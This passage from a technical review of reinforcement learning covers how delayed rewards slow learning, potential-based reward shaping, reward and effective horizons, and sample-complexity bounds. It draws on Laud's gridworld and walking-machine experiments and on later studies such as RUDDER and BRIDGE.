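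The first update explains most of this. If all estimates start at q, trying an action raises its estimate only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)q. With γ at 0.95 and q at −1, this threshold is −0.05. A mistake with a shaped reward above −0.05 therefore raises its estimate, and the learner tends to repeat it. With q at 1, the estimate of even the best action falls at first, and the learner has to try every action many times.

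Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-final state by the same amount:

Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)q − r

where r is the task's usual reward per step. The shift changes the total for every n-step path by the same amount, as long as the episode doesn't end on the way. It therefore leaves the reward horizon alone unless an ending is in sight, yet it decided whether the learner succeeded. In a grid task with a reward only at the goal, and with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. In a version with a reward of −1 per step, some runs with the correct shift converged very quickly and others not at all. With γ at 0.95 and q at 0, the shift adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode, even by running out of time, and some learners kept returning to the places where time had run out.

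So a reward horizon of 1 does not guarantee fast learning. For learners like Q-learning, these results add a second condition to Laud's account, that good moves must compare well with the learner's initial estimates.

The equivalence is less useful outside simple Q-learning. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict. Wiewiora noted that shaping might still have an added benefit when there are too many states for a table. Canonaco and colleagues examined two other methods. In one, value iteration, a program with a full model of the task improves all its estimates in repeated sweeps, and each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ at 0.99, a potential that removes 90% of the initial error saves about 229 sweeps, regardless of how accurate the final answer has to be. The saving in the Horizon-Learn bound, by contrast,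 is exponential.

The other method, policy gradient, adjusts the policy directly in proportion to the returns. Canonaco and colleagues proved that, with this method, shaping is the same as subtracting Φ(s) from each return. This leaves the average adjustment unchanged and, with a good potential, makes individual adjustments less noisy. If the learner still waits for complete returns, it gets the evidence no sooner. They also suggest obtaining the potential by solving a simplified version of the task, such as a map of rooms instead of individual cells, and using its values.

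### Making use of a shorter horizon

Horizon-Learn benefits from a short reward horizon because H is one of its inputs. An ordinary algorithm has no such input. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that potential-based rewards may not speed up such an algorithm, because it goes on exploring to find out about distant rewards even when the next reward would be enough. They therefore shorten the discount horizon as well. Given a guess h(s) at the value of each state, their method lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and changes the reward to

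r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original task. With λ at 0, the learner looks only one step ahead, and if h equals V, its reward is r + γV(s′), which ranks actions exactly as opportunity value does. With γ at 0.99, setting λ to 0.5 cuts the discount horizon from 100 steps to about 2. If h is a bad guess of V, it can lead to a bad policy, so the method raises λ as the learner gains experience.

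In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues compared guesses at state values taken from two poor policies, one random and one short-sighted. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain as the true values did. With λ at 0.5, the learner found the best policy using the random policy's values but failed using the short-sighted policy's. This fits Laud's view that feedback needs to rank actions correctly but can otherwise be inaccurate. The method also gives standard algorithms a way to exploit a short horizon, which Laud's theory lacked and his plans for future work had called for.

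*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain shaping rewards reduce the experience a learner needs. The proof builds on novelty-based exploration, in which the learner seeks out states it has rarely visited. It confirms Laud's general claim with a different argument. But the proof does not apply to every learner that receives shaped rewards, because the scheme it covers, like Horizon-Learn and the method of Cheng and colleagues, was designed to use the extra information.

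*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) defines the "subjective discount", the later idea closest to the reward horizon. For a given set of rewards, it is the lowest discount factor for which the intended policy is optimal at that factor and at every factor between it and the task's own. The learner still uses the task's own discount factor. A low subjective discount means only that a much more short-sighted learner would have reached the same policy.

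Sowerby and colleagues generated about ten million random sets of rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. Only 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal. Among these, a low subjective discount reliably predicted fast Q-learning, though the correlation was imperfect.

They then designed rewards with a linear program that maximises the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, for a chosen subjective discount. On the grid, the learner preferred the intended action on 88,364 of 100,000 steps with the designed rewards and on 83,666 with the usual rewards, an improvement of about 6%.

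A 60-state chain with a discount factor of 0.95 gave a wider range. The last column of the table shows each subjective discount converted to a discount horizon.

| Rewards on the chain | Subjective discount | Discount horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Step penalty, goal reward and equal rewards at 19 subgoals | 0.951 | 20.4 |
| Step penalty only | 0.925 | 13.3 |
| Step penalty and goal reward | 0.924 | 13.1 |
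| Designed rewards at the same subgoals, rising towards the goal | 0.823 | 5.7 |
| Designed reward for every state | 0.213 | 1.3 |

Q-learning was much faster when the subgoal rewards rose than when they were equal. Equal rewards made it slower than having no subgoals, as their higher subjective discount would suggest. Another set of rewards for every state, chosen to make the action gap nearly zero, did much worse than the designed set. The size of the gap therefore matters as well as the delay. Laud and DeJong's original definition also included the gap, through the ratio of noise to gap.

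These experiments support Laud's central claim, but the linear program has the same drawback as opportunity value, since the designer must already have the intended policy. On the small grid, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than at the one with the shortest look-ahead. Sowerby and colleagues suspect that this acts as a kind of regularisation that keeps a learner from fitting its early data too closely. The action gap may also contribute, because it tends to shrink as the program lowers the subjective discount.

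## When theory says delay slows learning, and when it does not

A delayed reward can slow learning in four ways. The learner may have to wait for the reward to arrive. Random events in the meantime may obscure the effect of the action. The learner may carry information about the reward back through earlier states only one step at a time. And it may have to happen on a long sequence of correct actions before it finds the reward at all. These effects grow with the delay at very different rates, as the table shows for delays of 10 and 100 decisions.

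| Source of the cost | What the learner pays | Delay of 10 | Delay of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a labelled reward | Extra reward lost, at 0.1 per wrong choice | At most 1 | At most 10 |
| Noise from the steps in between | Samples of each action | 54 | 541 |
| Value moving back one state at a time | Episodes | 10 | 100 |
| Random search for the one sequence of two-way choices that pays | Episodes, on average | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

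Only the cost of search grows exponentially, as the Horizon-Learn bound does.

### Waiting for labelled feedback

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two advertisements, but finds out whether the visitor clicked only after it has chosen advertisements for other visitors. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses problems of this kind, in which every reward arrives with a timestamp that identifies the decision it belongs to. The paper measures the effect of delay by regret, the reward the learner loses compared with always making the best single choice.

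If each advertisement has a fixed click rate, a delay adds to the regret but does not multiply it. One method takes an ordinary learning algorithm and keeps a queue of results for each action. When the algorithm selects an action whose queue contains a result, it receives that result at once. When the queue is empty, the website actually takes the action, and repeats it until a result arrives. An action's results all come from the same distribution, so their order doesn't matter and the algorithm learns as if there were no delay. The only added regret comes from repeating an inferior action while waiting for its results.

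Joulani and colleagues also adapted UCB1, an algorithm that chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate. With click rates of 15% and 5%, their regret bound over 100,000 visitors is about 921 clicks without delay. A delay of up to 100 visitors adds at most 10 clicks to the bound, and a delay of up to 1,000 adds at most 100.

Delay slows learning more if an opponent can choose the rewards, because old results may then be a poor guide to the next choice. Joulani and colleagues handled this case by running several copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own feedback before choosing again. With a delay of 99 steps there are 100 copies, and each makes one decision in a hundred. If the regret of a single copy grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the total is ten times what it would be without delay. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits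 with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best possible regret over n decisions is on the order of √(|A|n) + √D, where |A| is the number of actions and D is the sum of all the delays. With 100 actions and a delay of 99, that is only about twice the regret without delay.

These problems are easier than most reinforcement learning in two respects. A timestamp shows which action each reward belongs to, and the learner's choice doesn't affect the situations it will face later. A chess player who loses on move 60 has no such record linking the loss to a mistake on move 20. So lateness alone slows learning only modestly, and most of the difficulty of delayed reward must come from something else.

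### Noise from the steps in between

Suppose a learner compares two actions whose average returns differ by 1, and every later step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. After H steps, a single return has a variance of H. If the learner tries each action n times, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2H/n. To pick the better action with 95% confidence, the true difference has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

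n ≥ 2H × 1.645² ≈ 5.4H.

The number of samples therefore grows in proportion to the delay. Each sample takes H steps to collect, so the total experience grows with the square of the delay. When H is 100, the total for the two actions is about 108,000 steps.

A short reward horizon helps because the learner can ignore noise that comes after it. If a task lasts 100 steps but the two actions already differ by 1 after ten, the learner needs 54 samples of each action instead of 541. But the early difference may be smaller. If it is only 0.5 after ten steps, the learner needs about 216 samples of each, and if it is below 0.32, counting all 100 steps takes fewer samples than stopping at ten. The definition of the reward horizon requires the early ranking to be correct, but not that it take fewer samples to establish than a later one.

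The factor of 5.4H also holds only if the noise is independent from step to step. If the same random event shifted every reward in an episode by the same amount, the variance would be H² and the learner would need some 54,000 samples at H = 100. A task without randomness would need only one sample. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in the training of language models, likewise rejects any universal rule for how much the horizon multiplies the noise in policy-gradient learning. That noise also depends on how the adjustments for different actions vary together, on which episodes the policy produces, and on the baseline, an estimate of the expected return that the learner subtracts before judging an action.

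### Passing value back one state at a time

Q-learning avoids much of this noise because its target contains only the next reward and the current estimate for the next state. But this target also makes information about a reward spread slowly to earlier states. In the original corridor, with all estimates starting at zero, the first successful trip changes only the estimate for the last cell. The next trip changes the estimate for the cell before it, and the estimate for the first cell doesn't change until the tenth trip.

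This assumes that each update replaces the old estimate. Usually the learner moves its estimate only part of the way toward the new value, so it needs much more practice. The table shows how many trips straight to the far end the learner needs before its estimate for going right from the first cell exceeds the 0.2 at the door, if each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way. The last column is for Monte Carlo learning, which updates every cell using the actual return from the rest of the trip.

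| Bonus per step right | Reward horizon | Trips with Q-learning | Trips with Monte Carlo learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 74 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Shortening the reward horizon from 10 to 1 cuts the number of trips Q-learning needs by a factor of about ten, far less than the factor of thousands in the Horizon-Learn bound. It barely reduces the number for Monte Carlo learning, although that method would need more trips in a noisier corridor because its estimates include the randomness of every later step. Eligibility traces, which let a reward change the estimates for several recent states at once, are a compromise between the two methods.

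### Finding the reward at all

All these trips come after the learner has started to reach the far end. A learner that chooses at random gets there on average once in 1,024 episodes. With four actions instead of two, or 20 steps instead of ten, it gets there about once in a million episodes. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty of long tasks to the number of possible solutions, which often grows exponentially with the horizon.

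How much a delay must slow learning depends on what the learner can observe. Imagine a combination lock with ten positions and two actions at each, where every wrong action leads to the same recognisable dead end. Once a learner knows that the lock can't be opened from the dead end, it can remember which actions failed and make at most one mistake at each position, so it opens the lock within 11 episodes. If the lock instead shows a different display after every sequence of actions and gives no sign of success or failure until the end, the learner can do no better than to try the 1,024 complete sequences one by one. The delay is ten steps in both versions, but the first has 11 states and the second has about 2,000.

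Both locks would be easy if each correct action earned an immediate reward, because the learner could work out the correct action at each position separately, whatever the display showed.

### Redistributing a delayed reward

Some methods move the delayed reward earlier instead of adding new rewards. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al., 2018) traces the effects of delay to the two problems in the corridor table. Temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning correct wrong estimates slowly, while Monte Carlo methods learn from complete returns, which are noisy. The method gives each step its share of the reward as soon as the step occurs, so that the learner expects no further reward and only has to average immediate ones.

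A neural network finds the shares by predicting the returns of episodes the learner has already completed, updating its prediction after every step. If a step raises the prediction from 0.3 to 0.7, that step gets a reward of 0.4. The rewards in each episode still add up to the original return, so the best policy does not change.

In an experiment with 100 trials for each method and delay, Q-learning took about 19 times as long to learn as RUDDER when the delay was 10, and Monte Carlo learning took about three times as long. At a delay of 35, the ratios were about 100 and 13. Between these two delays, RUDDER's average learning time rose by only 9%, while Q-learning's rose almost sixfold. The delay grew 3.5-fold, so Q-learning's time grew faster than the delay, but far more slowly than if each extra step had multiplied learning time by even 1.5. On this task, at least, delay seems to slow Q-learning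 more because information about the reward passes back slowly through the steps than because the method searches blindly.

Redistribution resembles Laud's opportunity value, except that RUDDER has to estimate the learner's prospects under its current policy rather than the best one. In the corridor, if the learner moves at random, an episode that begins with a step right earns about 0.10 on average, mostly because the learner wanders back and leaves by the door. An episode that begins with a step left earns 0.2, so a perfect redistribution of these returns would favour the door. Redistribution can quickly credit the actions that led to a success, but the learner still has to succeed often enough to recognise which actions those are.

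*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler method that other researchers have tried, which is to divide the return equally among all the steps. A successful walk through the corridor would then earn 0.1 per step. Useful and useless steps within an episode would get the same credit, so the learner could tell them apart only by comparing many episodes.

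### The cube of the discount horizon

The slowdowns described so far come from particular tasks and particular learners. Theorists usually ask how much experience the best possible algorithm needs on the hardest task of a given size. For discounted tasks, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) found in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that this amount grows with the cube of the discount horizon.

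They assumed that the learner has a generative model, which is a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Such a learner never has to search for a reward. Their algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, uses the results to estimate the transition probabilities, and calculates Q-values from those estimates. With N combinations of state and action and rewards between 0 and 1, all the Q-values are within ε of the truth, with a chance of failure of at most δ, after a number of samples of the order of

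N · log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the discount horizon grows from 10 steps to 100 and the bound grows by a factor of 1,000.

The number of samples needed per action grows with the cube of the discount horizon, B = 1/(1−γ), because the total noise in a task is limited. The value of the next state can be anything up to B, so with n samples per action, the error from one step could be around B/√n. If errors of that size built up over B steps, the total would be B²/√n, and n would have to grow with the fourth power of B, as in earlier bounds. But the whole return also lies between 0 and B, so its variance is at most B². The variances of the separate steps have to fit within that total, so the noise cannot be at its maximum on every step. Azar and colleagues showed that the total error is then only about B^1.5/√n, so n only has to grow with the cube of B.

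They also argued that no algorithm can do better than the cube of the discount horizon in the worst case. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) find gaps in a 2013 version of the proof and prove a new lower limit for algorithms that fix the number of samples in advance. The cube still seems secure, because they also list an earlier result by Feng and colleagues that has the same power of the discount horizon and also covers algorithms that decide what to sample as they go.

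Two of the three powers arise because the error is measured in absolute terms, not as a fraction of the largest possible return. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the largest possible return rises from 10 to 100, so an error of 0.1 falls from 1% of the maximum to 0.1%. If the learner always has to come within 1% of the maximum, the bound grows tenfold instead of a thousandfold. The original theorem covered only errors below 1, but the new bound holds for errors up to the largest possible return.

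The formula does not depend on when the rewards become informative. For a given discount factor and number of states, it gives the same result for a task with a reward horizon of 1 as for one in which all the evidence arrives late. It therefore cannot be used to test Laud's claim about added rewards, which compares different rewards for the same task.

Zurek and Chen also studied tasks that never end and have no discounting, where the learner tries to maximise its average reward per step. The bound on the number of samples needed is proportional to the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the diameter is 100 steps instead of ten, the bound is ten times higher. The bound therefore grows with the time it takes to recover from a mistake, however long the learner runs.

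### Bounds without a horizon

In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal noted that practitioners find long tasks very hard, yet the best theoretical bounds depended only superficially on the horizon. They suspected that the technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could remove those assumptions and prove a lower bound that grows with the length of the task.

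They conjectured that, if the total reward in an episode is at most 1, a learner needs on the order of |S||A|T/ε² episodes, where |S| is the number of states and T is the task length. A contextual bandit problem, which has only one decision per episode and therefore a reward horizon of 1, requires about |S||A|/ε² episodes. Under the conjecture, a 1,000-step task could take 1,000 times as many episodes as a one-step task.

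Wang and colleagues refuted it in 2020 with a method that needs a number of episodes growing only with the logarithm of T, or a power of it. Their method was far too slow to run, because it evaluates a huge collection of candidate policies. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found an efficient algorithm that needs about

|S||A|/ε² + |S|²|A|/ε

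episodes, multiplied by logarithmic factors. For small ε the first term dominates, and it is the same as for a contextual bandit.

Their algorithm adds a bonus to its estimate of any action it has rarely tried. The bonus makes the action look attractive until the learner has tried it often enough to estimate its value well, so the learner explores systematically instead of depending on lucky sequences. When a task has few states, the learner can need few episodes even if each one is long, because it revisits the same states within an episode. With ten states and 1,000 steps per episode, for example, it visits each state 100 times per episode on average, and each visit provides more data about where its actions lead.

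*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives a bound that does not depend on the task length but grows exponentially with the number of states. Later researchers reduced this growth to a polynomial. The latest bound, in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a leading term that again matches that of a contextual bandit.

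One of their ideas is easy to state. The best expected reward from a given state can only fall as the number of remaining steps falls. If the values are rounded down to multiples of 0.01 in a task with ten states, they can therefore change at most 1,000 times over the whole episode. The learner has to be accurate for about 1,000 sets of values, even if the episode lasts a million steps. (The actual proof uses a more elaborate kind of rounding, because simple rounding can add noise.)

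The next table evaluates the formulas for a task with ten states, two actions, episodes of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the rough size of each value is meaningful.

| Bound | Dependence on task length | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a contextual bandit | None | 2,000 |
| Conjectured minimum, 2018 | Proportional | 2 million |
| First logarithmic bound, 2020 | Logarithmic | 1.6 billion |
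| Efficient logarithmic bound, 2020 | Logarithmic | 4,000 |
| First polynomial bound without task length | None | 800 billion |
| Newest bound without task length, 2026 | None | 8 billion |

For a task of this size, the efficient logarithmic bound is much more useful than the newest one. Going from 1,000 steps to a million only doubles the logarithm, whereas the newest bound includes a term of |S|⁸|A|³/ε. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether this term is necessary. Their result matters mainly to the theoretical question of whether a long task must be harder than a short one.

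### Why this does not contradict Laud

Laud's theory treats delay as the main obstacle to learning, while horizon-free bounds seem to imply that it is harmless. The difference arises partly because those bounds limit the total reward. In the noise example, two actions differed by 1 while the noise accumulated over H steps. Suppose that noise consists of fair coin flips worth 1 or −1. With H at 100, the rewards must shrink by a factor of about 200 to keep the range of the return within 1, so the difference between the two actions shrinks to 0.005. To tell them apart, the learner needs an ε below 0.005, which makes 1/ε² greater than 40,000. The delay no longer appears in the formula, but it still slows learning by requiring a smaller tolerance ε.

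The same conversion explains why many published bounds still contain powers of the task length, T. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives a bound proportional to T³ for learners that explore before they know the rewards, with rewards of up to 1 on every step. If the permitted error grows in proportion to T, two of those powers disappear. The third remains because the bound covers tasks whose transition probabilities can change from step to step, so experience at step 5 may be useless at step 6. Zhang and colleagues assume that the probabilities stay the same, and note that if they can change, extra dependence on the task length is unavoidable.

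Exploration explains another part of the difference. Horizon-free algorithms are designed to try actions they have rarely taken. The bounds do not cover a learner that acts at random until it finds a reward, and such a learner still needs the 1,024 episodes in the corridor.

The remaining factor is the number of states, which is treated as small and fixed in the horizon-free bounds. On a grid of a million cells with four actions and ε = 0.1, the term |S||A|/ε² comes to 400 million episodes, and |S|²|A|/ε comes to 40 trillion. Laud's bound counts only the cells along one good route. The lock with a different display for every sequence is consistent with both accounts. Its delay is only ten steps, but its number of states grows exponentially with the delay, so a horizon-free bound also grows exponentially with the delay.

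The two theories predict different amounts of benefit from the same change in rewards. In a small task, a learner that explores systematically should gain little from a shorter reward horizon, because it would soon find the delayed reward anyway. The gain should be largest when there are far too many states to visit and the learner explores mostly at random. The gain should also be larger for learners that pass value back one step at a time than for those that use complete returns, unless the returns are very noisy.

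## Experiments in simulated tasks

Laud tested his theory on two simulated tasks, a walking machine and a large grid. In both, a standard Q-learning program usually took the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise chose one at random. Later researchers ran larger tests with neural networks on video games and simulated robots.

### Delayed advice for a walking machine

The walking machine has two rounded feet on straight legs, joined by a bar at the top. It moves forward by rocking from side to side and swinging whichever leg is off the ground. For each step, the learner chooses one of four pushes for the rocking and one of four for the swing, which gives 16 actions. An episode lasts about 30 steps, and the reward for each step is its length. The learner gets this feedback immediately, but it can be misleading because an overlong step may leave the machine unable to take another.

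In their 2003 paper, Laud and DeJong added a shaping reward that had worked well in their earlier research and varied how often the learner received it. One learner received it after every action. For two others, the program stored the shaping rewards for 5 or 15 actions and then gave the learner their average. A fourth learner received no shaping. The table shows how many episodes each learner needed before it walked 11 metres, averaged over ten runs.

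| Shaping reward | Episodes to reach 11 m |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

More frequent advice clearly led to faster learning. But if the reward horizon H is the interval between pieces of advice, learning took only 3.2 times as long when the horizon was 15 times as long. Across the three shaped versions, learning time grew roughly as H^0.4. By contrast, in the Horizon-Learn bound with 16 actions, raising the horizon from 1 to 5 would multiply the number of policies alone by at least 65,000.

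Even the effect of H^0.4 may not come entirely from delay. The learner received only an average, once per interval, so the total amount of shaping fell to a fifth in one version and a fifteenth in the other. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect of delay. Giving the learner the sum instead of the average would have kept the total the same.

The interval is also only a rough guide to the horizon. The shaping reward comes immediately for an action at the end of an interval, but only after the whole interval for one at the start, so the average delay is 3 decisions in the 5-action version and 8 in the 15-action version. Laud and DeJong inferred the horizon instead of calculating it. They reasoned that such successful shaping must give fairly accurate feedback, and that the horizon must therefore match the interval.

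### Horizons from 1 to 198 on a grid

The gridworld in Laud's thesis gives much finer control over the horizon. The learner must cross a 100-by-100 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. A move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives a reward of about 645, and γ is 0.99. The shortest route takes 198 moves.

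To set the horizon, Laud divided the grid into diagonal bands, each H steps wide, and used potential-based shaping. The potential was a cell's true value on the diagonals where two bands met, and the lowest true value in the band everywhere else. Moves within a band therefore earned almost identical shaping rewards, and the learner found out whether it had made progress only when it crossed into the next band.

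He ran each version 100 times. He tested the current policy at regular intervals and counted the learner as finished when three policies in a row needed fewer than 300 steps on average. Between horizons of 1 and 10, each extra step slowed learning. The trend continued over most of the range, and at a horizon of 198 the shaped learner did hardly any better than one without shaping.

The plot of learning time against horizon has a kink near 100, after which it rises more slowly. Some learning curves for longer horizons cross the curve for 100. Laud attributes this to the shape of the grid. Up to the middle of the grid, each extra step of horizon brings a longer diagonal within reach, but after that the diagonals get shorter, so each step adds fewer new cells to search. The reward for reaching the end of the first band also rises quickly beyond this point.

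Laud gives learning times of about 0.8 million actions for a horizon of 12 and about 3.5 million for a horizon of 34. Between these two points, learning time grew roughly as H^1.4, which is steeper than for the walking machine but far slower than exponential growth. The number of cells within H steps of the starting corner grows roughly as H², while the number of possible action sequences grows as 4^H, or by a factor of about 18 trillion between these two horizons. Unlike Horizon-Learn, Q-learning applies what it learns about a cell to every route through it.

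In this experiment, a shorter horizon also gave the learner more information about the grid. With a horizon of 1, the shaping rewards contained the true values of all 10,000 cells, compared with about 830 cells for a horizon of 12 and about 295 for a horizon of 34. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is like starting a Q-learning program with more or fewer correct estimates. The results therefore cannot separate the benefit of earlier feedback from the benefit of knowing more about the grid in advance.

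In another experiment, Laud kept the true values on diagonals H steps apart but set the potential of every other cell to −35. Learning was again faster with closer diagonals. But as the spacing grew, shaping lost its benefit much sooner than it had with the bands, because random moves made even a good policy miss the diagonals more often. The true reward horizon may have been longer than the spacing. The spacing alone predicted learning time poorly.

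Exact values mattered less than one might expect. Laud also tried placing subgoals only along the left and top walls, with potentials based on a rough guess that each step of progress was worth 35. This learner reached the best policy about as soon as the one with true values on the diagonals. With subgoals four steps apart, its performance later declined slightly, possibly because it sometimes turned back towards the left wall to reach one.

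The largest gain came from opportunity value, Laud's ideal shaping reward. To make the test harder, he drew the learner's initial estimates at random from between −75 and 75. Within two million actions, all the shaped learners were within a few hundred steps of the best possible performance. Without shaping, it took about 19 million actions to learn any policy that reached the goal in fewer than 5,000 steps. Multiplying the combined reward by 2 or 10 made learning faster still.

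Dynamic shaping, in which the learner learns the potentials during training, needed far less information. The learner finished in about 0.8 million actions when told only that moves up and to the right were progress, and in about 3.5 million when told about only one of those directions. These times match those for horizons of 12 and 34 with the bands, but Laud warns against concluding that dynamic shaping produced those horizons, because some of the time went into learning the potentials and the horizons may have been shorter.

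### Fast learning of the wrong gait

The potentials on the grid could not change which policy was best. For the walking machine, Laud's thesis used a shaping reward without this protection. It penalised every step by the amount that the machine's rocking and leg swing differed from an intended gait:

F = −|A_r − a_r| − |A_s − a_s|

Here A_r and A_s are the intended sizes of the rocking and the swing, and a_r and a_s are the actual ones. Laud guessed three gaits (small, medium and large) and took a fourth from the best policy that an unshaped learner had found. The fourth was only for comparison, since a designer would not normally have it.

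He also tested a version in which the learner adjusted the intended gait itself. For the first 500 episodes it acted at random and received no shaping. The program rated each step by the average walking speed minus the speed at which the swinging foot hit the ground, and used the ratings to improve A_r and A_s. The table shows the approximate distance walked after training, averaged over ten runs of up to 10,000 episodes.

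| Intended gait at the start | Gait kept fixed | Gait adjusted by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 m | 11.5 m |
| Medium | 7 m | 11.5 m |
| Large | 12.5 m | 13 m |
| From the best unshaped policy | 12 m | 12 m |

Without shaping, the machine quickly learned to stumble about 6 metres and eventually walked about 12. The fixed small gait therefore left it worse off than a machine trained without shaping was almost at the start of training. The shaping penalty came after every step and the machine learned quickly, but it learned to shuffle.

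Laud's theory allows for this, because the small gait did not meet his requirement that actions that look good in the short run also be good in the original task. The result was a different task, which probably had a short horizon and a worse best policy. A designer who knows only that feedback is prompt cannot tell whether the requirement is met.

When the gait was adjusted first, the result was much less sensitive to the initial guess, and the machine still reached 11 metres sooner than without shaping. Laud then repeated the test on a larger version with about 59,000 states instead of 2,000 and random variation in the strength of each push. The unshaped learner walked less than 8 metres after 10,000 episodes, while the learner with an adjusted gait walked more than 10. It had passed the unshaped learner's best distance after only 2,000 episodes. This fits the prediction that shaping helps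 more when there are more states to explore, although Laud had to divide the shaping reward by four because it was overwhelming the reward for distance.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues asked more broadly in 2023 why some tasks are easy for modern learners and others nearly impossible. Their answer, the effective horizon, resembles the reward horizon but counts late rewards differently. They define it using a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP).

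GORP settles on one action at a time, starting with the first. It tries every sequence of k actions and then acts at random until the end of the episode, repeating this m times for each sequence. It averages the total rewards, keeps the first action of the best sequence, and moves on to the next time step. In a task with T time steps and A actions, the whole procedure takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience. Since Aᵏm equals A^(k + log_A m), the effective horizon is

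k + log_A m

for the choice of k that makes this smallest, with m just large enough to give at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For example, if a task has four actions and GORP needs to look only one action ahead but must repeat each trial 64 times, the effective horizon is 1 + 3 = 4. Searching four actions ahead without repetition would cost the same.

Unlike the reward horizon, the effective horizon accounts for the sampling needed to average out noise. More importantly, GORP counts all rewards up to the end of the episode, whereas Laud's local problem ends after H actions.

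Suppose a task has two actions at every step, one of them correct, and each correct action earns 1 until the learner makes its first mistake. A correct first action followed by random play earns about 2 on average, and a wrong one earns nothing. If the learner receives all its rewards at the end instead, these averages and the effective horizon stay the same, but the reward horizon rises from 1 to T. In the original corridor, the two horizons are much closer. Random play after a few steps toward the far end usually doesn't reach it, so GORP has to search eight actions ahead before its estimated value for the far end (0.25) exceeds that for the door (0.2).

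To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 tasks without randomness. It contains shortened versions of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid puzzles from MiniGrid. The tasks last between 10 and 200 steps and have anywhere from tens to tens of millions of states. A program listed every state and transition in each task so that the researchers could calculate the true values.

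The researchers found that in 104 of the 155 tasks, a learner could play perfectly by choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. They then trained two standard methods, DQN and PPO, for five million steps on each task. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, and PPO is a policy-gradient method that also uses a neural network. PPO found the best policy in 95 tasks. Assuming random later play was enough to choose the best actions in 80 of these, but in only 24 of the 60 tasks that PPO failed to solve.

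The next table compares how well several measures predict learning time. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure put the tasks in exactly the right order of difficulty. The typical error is the median factor by which a prediction was too high or too low.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
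| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Time for random play to visit everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Worst case for the task length | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |

The effective planning window is the closest of these to Laud's measure, because it ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps. It ranked the tasks fairly well but greatly overestimated how long they would take, as the Horizon-Learn bound does for Laud's own tasks. The effective horizon, which also allows for random play after the search, avoided most of this error but can still be far off for a single task. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the bound of 10.2 on the effective horizon gives an upper limit of about 180 million steps of experience, while PPO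 and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

In a test close to Laud's question, Laidlaw and colleagues changed the rewards but kept the task the same. They used potential-based shaping to make 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles and compared the predicted and actual changes in learning time. For PPO, the correlation was 0.48 for the effective horizon and 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, it was 0.35 for the effective horizon and 0.70 for the planning window. The planning window, which is similar to Laud's measure, thus predicted the effect of shaping best for DQN, the learner most similar to his.

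Shaping usually changed learning time only slightly, by at most a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN in about half the cases. These factors are also the typical errors of the measures that ignore rewards, since those measures predict no change from shaping. The effective horizon had larger typical errors, a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, so it was better at ranking the changes than at predicting their size. Laud's much larger gains came from a bigger grid and from potentials that often contained true values.

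The results may not carry over to every kind of task. The effective horizon ignores generalisation, where a learner applies what it has learned in one state to similar states, and calculating it requires a full list of states and transitions. Such a list is impractical to compile for full-length Atari games, so the researchers ran GORP itself on seven of them. It did better than both PPO and DQN in two games and better than one of them in three more. The BRIDGE tasks also contain no randomness, though the researchers extended their analysis to random environments in 2024.

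### Shorter horizons for learning from recorded data

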